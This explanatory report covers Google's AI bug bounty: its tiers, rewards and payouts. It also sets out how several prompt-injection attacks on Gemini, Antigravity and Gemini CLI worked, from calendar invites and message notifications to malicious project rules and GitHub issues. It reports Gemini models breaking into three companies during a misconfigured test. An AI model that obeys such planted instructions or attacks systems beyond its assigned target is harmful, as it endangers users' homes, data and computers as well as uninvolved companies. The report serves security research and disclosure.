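The case would not qualify as an abuse risk either. Google defines one as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. This definition still assumes that someone exploits the feature, but the user who wrote "send this to Mike" was using it normally.

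Accidents probably belong with the "alignment issues" that Google directs to in-product feedback, since Google says on its SAIF 2.0 page that accidental rogue actions are sometimes called misalignment. But TechRadar quotes Google as calling alignment issues "content-based". That description doesn't fit an email that an agent sends to a stranger by mistake, because the text may be fine and the fault is in where the agent sent it.

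An accident can become an attack if someone learns to cause it. A user who reports that a shopping agent misread a button and bought something has described a malfunction. But a researcher who builds a page that reliably makes other people's agents place orders has a much better claim under S1, even if the page contains no hidden instruction. Both cases involve the same weakness, so the bounty can lead Google to fix some causes of accidents if an attacker could exploit them.

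### Rewards by product

The AI VRP groups products into three tiers. The flagship tier contains AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier contains AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the other Workspace applications. The "other" tier contains most of the remaining AI integrations in Google products.

According to SecurityWeek, the top base reward for changes to a victim's account or data is $20,000 in flagship products and $15,000 in standard ones. The article also gives $10,000 for the "other" tier, but in a sentence that seems to be about data exfiltration. Rogue actions pay at least as much as exfiltration in the flagship and standard tiers, so $10,000 is a reasonable estimate for rogue actions in the "other" tier.

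The tiers depend more on the product than on the agent's power. An attack that made Jules damage a victim's code could do more harm than one that added a false appointment to a calendar, yet the calendar is in the higher tier. The requirement for a security impact may offset this, because the panel could reject the calendar report or pay less for it.

According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the separate bounty for the Chrome browser now has its own reward categories for problems in AI features, so a rogue action by an assistant built into Chrome could fall under that bounty's rules instead of these tiers.

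A $20,000 reward is moderate compared with Google's rewards for conventional flaws. In the February 2025 rules, Google offered up to $101,010 for running an attacker's code on its servers. It offered $20,000, $15,000 or $10,000, depending on the application, for cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code in a victim's browser) in Google's own web services. Those amounts match the known rogue-action rewards and the estimate for the "other" tier. The similar pricing makes sense because both kinds of attack let an outsider act through a victim's logged-in account, though Google may not have set the AI rewards with that comparison in mind.

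### From $20,000 to $30,000

The often-quoted maximum of $30,000 includes bonuses. Miliani quotes Google as saying that the AI VRP uses the same "report quality and novelty bonus multipliers" as its general program, and that these could raise a single reward to that amount. The launch coverage does not include the size of each multiplier.

Under the February 2025 rules, an exceptional report earned 1.5 times the base reward, which would raise $20,000 to $30,000. To qualify, a researcher had to analyse the root cause and propose a patch or another effective mitigation. A low-quality report earned half the base reward, or $10,000 on the same base. Those rules had no novelty bonus, so Google must have revised the scheme before the AI VRP adopted it.

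A quality multiplier of 1.2 and a novelty bonus of $5,000 would also produce the maximum, but only if Google added the bonus before multiplying:

($20,000 + $5,000) × 1.2 = $30,000

If Google multiplied first, the result would be $1,000 lower:

($20,000 × 1.2) + $5,000 = $29,000

In the older rules, Google adjusted the base reward before applying the quality multiplier. In one of its examples, Google lowered the usual $500 reward to $200 because the flaw was hard to exploit, then multiplied by 1.5 for an exceptional report and paid $300. Google might add a fixed novelty bonus before the quality multiplier too. But its phrase "novelty bonus multipliers" could also mean that novelty multiplies the reward, in which case the order would make no difference.

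### How much Google has paid

Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in 2025, including $390,000 under the new program, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. The $890,000 was about 5% of the $17.1 million Google paid in all bounties that year.

Other outlets divide the money differently. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* attributes $350,000 of the $890,000 to the new program, while SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes all of it to the AI VRP. SecurityWeek's version is hard to reconcile with the program's October launch, because a large part of the money came from an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April, where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google.

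heise online's figures leave $500,000 for AI bugs outside the new program in 2025, which is more than the $430,000 or so that Google had reported for the two years before the launch. Google may have paid for some older reports after October, or the annual total may include AI bugs from other programs, such as the flaws that researchers found in Gemini on Android devices.

None of these figures covers rogue actions alone. The $390,000 would cover 19 rogue actions in flagship products at the full base reward, or many more minor bugs and no rogue actions. The Tokyo event paid an average of about $5,700 per report, well below the later S1 maximum, but it took place under the earlier rules and covered many kinds of AI bugs.

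### Changes in 2026

Google raised rewards for some Chrome flaws in October 2026, according to *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026). In November it introduced a $250,000 reward for research that demonstrates full administrative control in its cloud, according to *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026). Neither change concerned the AI VRP, whose reported scope and amounts date from its launch.

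On 1 October 2026, Google also stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software bounty. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The freeze does not close the AI VRP. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) explains that Google already directs reports of flaws in its open-source projects to that program when the flaws are closely linked to its AI products.

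The freeze could still affect the AI VRP indirectly, because Google encouraged researchers to look for bugs in its other programs instead, and some of the people who sent automated reports to the open-source program may do so. Reports without a working demonstration on a victim's account should be easy to reject under S1, but someone at Google still has to read them.

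## Reported rogue actions in Google products

Google illustrates the rogue-actions category with an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home, its smart-home service, unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. The example comes from the program's rules and is not a reported incident.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes the closest documented case, in which the researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant open the windows of an apartment. They reported the attack to Google on 22 February 2025, more than seven months before the AI VRP began. heise online illustrates the category with a manipulated calendar entry, an example so similar that Google may have taken it from this study.

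### From an invitation to an open window

The three researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, tested Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. In these assistants, a central model called the orchestrator plans the response to a request and assigns parts of the work to specialised agents. A calendar agent can read, create and delete events, and a Google Home agent can operate lights, locks and other appliances.

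The attacker sends the victim an invitation with an instruction in its title, and needs only the victim's email address to do so. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default setting. They also point out that a rule against unknown senders wouldn't stop an attacker who is the victim's spouse, boss or former friend.

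The planted instruction has no effect until the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent then fetches the event titles and passes them to the orchestrator, along with the instruction. Google had tried to contain such problems by preventing one agent from starting another and by keeping each agent's working context private. But the orchestrator needs the calendar agent's output to answer the user, and it can start any agent. The instruction therefore reaches the orchestrator, the only component that can call the Home agent.

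The researchers used a delayed trigger, set off by the user's next polite reply, so Gemini opened the windows when the user thanked it for reading out the events. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to do something, but only something many people do several times a day.

### Fourteen scenarios

The study covers 14 scenarios in five classes. Short-term context poisoning affects a single conversation and includes offensive text, spam and phishing. Long-term memory poisoning plants false information that lasts into later conversations. In tool misuse, the agent that read the instruction also carries it out, as when the calendar agent deletes an event. In automatic agent invocation, a different agent carries out the instruction, for example by opening the windows, turning on the boiler or controlling the lights.

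The last class, automatic app invocation, involves apps other than Gemini on an Android phone. The researchers made the phone download a file, open a web page that revealed the user's approximate location, and join a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. They also used the browser to send out the titles of six meetings and the subject line of an email. The remaining scenario is a worm that would steal a victim's contacts and email itself to them.

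The abstract says the study demonstrates all 14 attacks, but the paper describes experiments for only 11. Of the other three, phishing is inferred from the spam experiment, the worm is inferred from the email experiment, and memory poisoning is based on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The email theft experiment took only a subject line, though the same route could presumably carry more.

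The researchers ran all the experiments on their own Gemini accounts. The results show that the attacks worked on products Google was offering to the public, but not how often they would succeed against other people.

### What "73% High-Critical" means

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk assessment method from car cybersecurity. They rated each scenario's impact and likelihood, then looked up the combination in a table to get a risk level from very low to critical.

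The impact rating is the highest of four separate ratings for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. A financial loss of under $100 is minor, for example, and one of over $10,000 is critical. The likelihood rating is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The scores cover the equipment, expertise, prior knowledge, preparation time and window of opportunity the attacker needs, and how much the victim has to do.

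A typical attack in the study needs a laptop (3), the skills of a computer science graduate (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common request to Gemini (2):

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

A rating of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely", a label that describes how easy an attack is, not how often it happens. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described indirect prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly rare", which is compatible with the study's rating.

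The 73% figure is the share of scenarios that the authors rated high, very high or critical, not the share of users at risk or of attacks that succeeded. The paper lists ten such scenarios out of 14, which is 71%. The authors may have counted the Zoom attack twice, because they demonstrated it through both an invitation and an email. That would make the count 11 out of 15, or 73%.

The figure depends more on the impact scale than on the likelihood scores. If every attack were rated only "likely", all ten scenarios would still be high or above. Four of the ten have only a moderate impact: offensive text, the boiler, the lights and the user's location. The lights and boiler are rated moderate because even a negligible physical effect counts as moderate on the safety scale. On the operational scale they are minor, since the user can switch them off again. Rating those two as minor overall would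 leave eight of the 14 scenarios at high risk or above, or 57%, and lowering all four would leave six, or 43%.

The six most serious scenarios don't depend on that choice. They are the open windows, the Zoom stream, the theft of emails, the theft of meeting details, phishing and the worm, though only the first four were demonstrated.

### Google's fixes and the lower estimate

Google asked the researchers to wait 90 days before publishing, met them in March and sent a statement for the paper on 26 June 2025. In the statement, Google thanked them for helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working. Google may have meant that nobody had used them on a real victim.

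Google said it now required explicit approval for potentially risky operations involving Workspace data, other apps or devices. It improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier model that filters malicious instructions out of content. It then reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests, which it said confirmed that the defences worked. Neither the paper nor the statement mentions a reward.

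Nassi and colleagues estimated that good defences would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. They did not get this estimate by attacking Gemini again after Google's fixes. They assumed a set of defences that they had proposed themselves, including stricter separation between agents and user confirmation when an operation involves outside data. They then judged that an attacker would need a cluster of GPUs (the processors used for AI), expert skills, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation:

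(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17

This average is just below 1.2, the point at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". One more point on any of the six scores would raise it to 1.33 and move the six most serious scenarios back to high risk. That would happen if an attacker needed one GPU server instead of a cluster.

### The scenarios under the later bounty rules

The categories below are inferred from the AI VRP's later rules, and neither Google nor the researchers assigned them.

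| Scenario | Researchers' risk rating | Probable AI VRP category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows | Critical | Rogue action | A burglar could get in |
| Switching on lights or the boiler | High | Rogue action, if the report shows a security impact | A stranger controls devices in the home, but the damage may be small |
| Deleting calendar events | Medium | Rogue action, on the same condition | The victim's data changes, but perhaps with little effect on security |
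| Stealing emails | Critical | Sensitive data exfiltration | Private information reaches the attacker |
| Poisoning memory | Low | Context manipulation | The false information persists in later conversations |
| Producing offensive text | High | Probably none | Google sends content problems to product feedback |

The researchers' ratings and the AI VRP's priorities differ most on offensive text. In the experiment, Google Assistant read out a fake medical result and abuse aimed at the user. The researchers rated this above a deleted appointment because it could seriously distress someone. Under the AI VRP, the deleted appointment is more likely to earn a reward because it changes the victim's data.

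Excluding offensive text makes less sense here than for a jailbreak, because the victim asked only about meetings and heard abuse that a stranger had written. But S1 requires a change to an account or data, which speech alone doesn't make.

### Reports that become public

Few reports become public in as much detail as the calendar study. Google held its first hacking event devoted to AI in Tokyo in April 2025, but its annual review does not break down the reports or rewards by type of attack. A second event, in Mexico City that October, produced a combined 107 reports on AI, Android and cloud products. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* gave its initial payout, and Google later put the figure at $566,000.

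Most of the detailed accounts come from security companies, which can attract customers by publishing alarming findings. The dates and Google's replies in these accounts are useful evidence, but the companies' choice of cases is a poor guide to how common rogue actions are.

### The windows open again

On 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement, SafeBreach reported that it could again produce almost all the effects of the calendar study, this time with instructions in message notifications from apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and SMS. In SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), Or Yair, who co-wrote the calendar study, describes opening windows and starting a Zoom stream through Gemini's voice assistant.

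Google's earlier fixes blocked the delayed trigger from the calendar study, which Gemini refused every time Yair tried it. The new attack made the user's ordinary "yes" look like consent to an action the user didn't know about. It worked only if the victim asked Gemini to read out notifications and then answered a harmless-sounding question. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes the attack as especially worrying for drivers and others who use the assistant hands-free.

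The attack exploited a weakness in user approval, one of Google's main defences. A confirmation protects the user only if the software applies the answer to the question the user meant to answer. The attack also makes the researchers' lower risk estimate look optimistic, because Yair describes trial and error and doesn't mention using a GPU cluster. It isn't a direct test of the estimate, since Google hadn't deployed exactly the defences the researchers had assumed.

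Some effects were new. In the calendar study, Yair's team had failed to make Gemini save anything to its long-term memory. The new method made Gemini save a false name for the user and schedule a daily task to read the user's recent messages. Under the AI VRP, the false name would probably count as context manipulation. The scheduled task would more plausibly count as a rogue action because Gemini would keep carrying it out.

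Google acknowledged the flaws and confirmed on 14 November 2025 that an improved content classifier stopped the attacks. Google applied the fix on its servers, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. SafeBreach published its account in June 2026 without mentioning a reward.

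### Two verdicts on Antigravity

Google launched Antigravity, a programming tool whose agents write code and run commands, on 18 November 2025. The security company Mindgard reported a flaw in it the next day. A software project can include a file of rules for the agent, and Mindgard showed that a malicious rule could make the agent replace one of Antigravity's configuration files. The user only had to open the project, mark it as trusted and send the agent any message. Antigravity then ran the attacker's commands every time it started, even after a reinstall.

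Google closed the report after 48 hours as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", according to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025). In its message, however, Google wrote that it already knew about the issue and paid only for first reports. It referred to a public page of known issues, which covered data theft and code execution through prompt injection. Willison (2025) noted that these issues were ineligible for rewards and that Google was working to fix them, which is hard to reconcile with the label "intended behavior".

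Mindgard argued that its report matched neither known issue. It said this wasn't prompt injection because the agent was following project rules, as Google had designed it to do. That argument is weak, because an outsider can write those rules and the user may never read them. Marking a project as trusted doesn't show that the user wants commands from the project's author to run at every launch, particularly since Antigravity's agent doesn't work in untrusted projects.

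Mindgard's other argument, that Google's known issue on code execution did not cover its attack, is stronger. The entry applied when users let the agent run some commands automatically, and Google asked researchers to report attacks that worked with that setting off, as Mindgard's did. By 25 November, Google had reopened the report, asked about another setting and passed the bug to the product team. Mindgard also complained that Google had not told it about broadening the wording of the known issues.

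In another Antigravity report, the security company Pillar Security found that a malicious file or web page could lead the agent to run an attacker's code on the user's computer if the user simply let the agent read it. The attack worked even in Secure Mode, the strictest setting, which confines commands to an isolated environment. One of the agent's file-search tools ran before Secure Mode checked anything, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*. Rules enforced outside the model protect the user only if every tool call goes through them. Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google fixed it on 28 February and paid a bounty, though CyberScoop does not give the amount.

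Both attacks could give an outsider control of a developer's computer, yet Google paid for Pillar's report and initially rejected Mindgard's. Pillar's report may have been easier to accept because its attack bypassed a protection Google offered specifically for this danger. But Mindgard found that its attack also worked in the most restrictive settings it tried, so the difference in severity doesn't seem large enough to explain the initial rejection.

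### An attack without a user

In August 2026, Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* described an attack that required no action from a user. Google's developers had set up Gemini CLI, an open-source coding agent, to process issues that the public posted on its GitHub page. A malicious issue could lead to commands running in that automated process. The attacker could then take a stored credential and use its excessive permissions to gain editing rights over a Google Cloud project.

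Google said the project was a sandbox used only for this automation, which limits the harm Pillar demonstrated. Pillar replied that the permission came from a setup Google also recommended to other developers, whose projects might contain more valuable data. The attacker gained access through the injection, but most of the potential damage came from the permissions.

### Break-ins without an attacker

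Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini models broke into three companies' systems in May 2026 without any outsider directing them. The security firm Irregular was testing the models' hacking abilities and had apparently misconfigured the test, which let the models reach the open web. Google confirmed the break-ins, and the models reportedly took no information.

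Irregular wanted the models to hack something, but not those companies. The mistake resembles an email to the wrong Mike, because the models took the right kind of action against the wrong target. It fits SAIF's definition of an accidental rogue action, although much of the fault lay with the people who set up the test. The companies suffered real intrusions, but the incident would not qualify under S1 because nobody had attacked Gemini to cause them.
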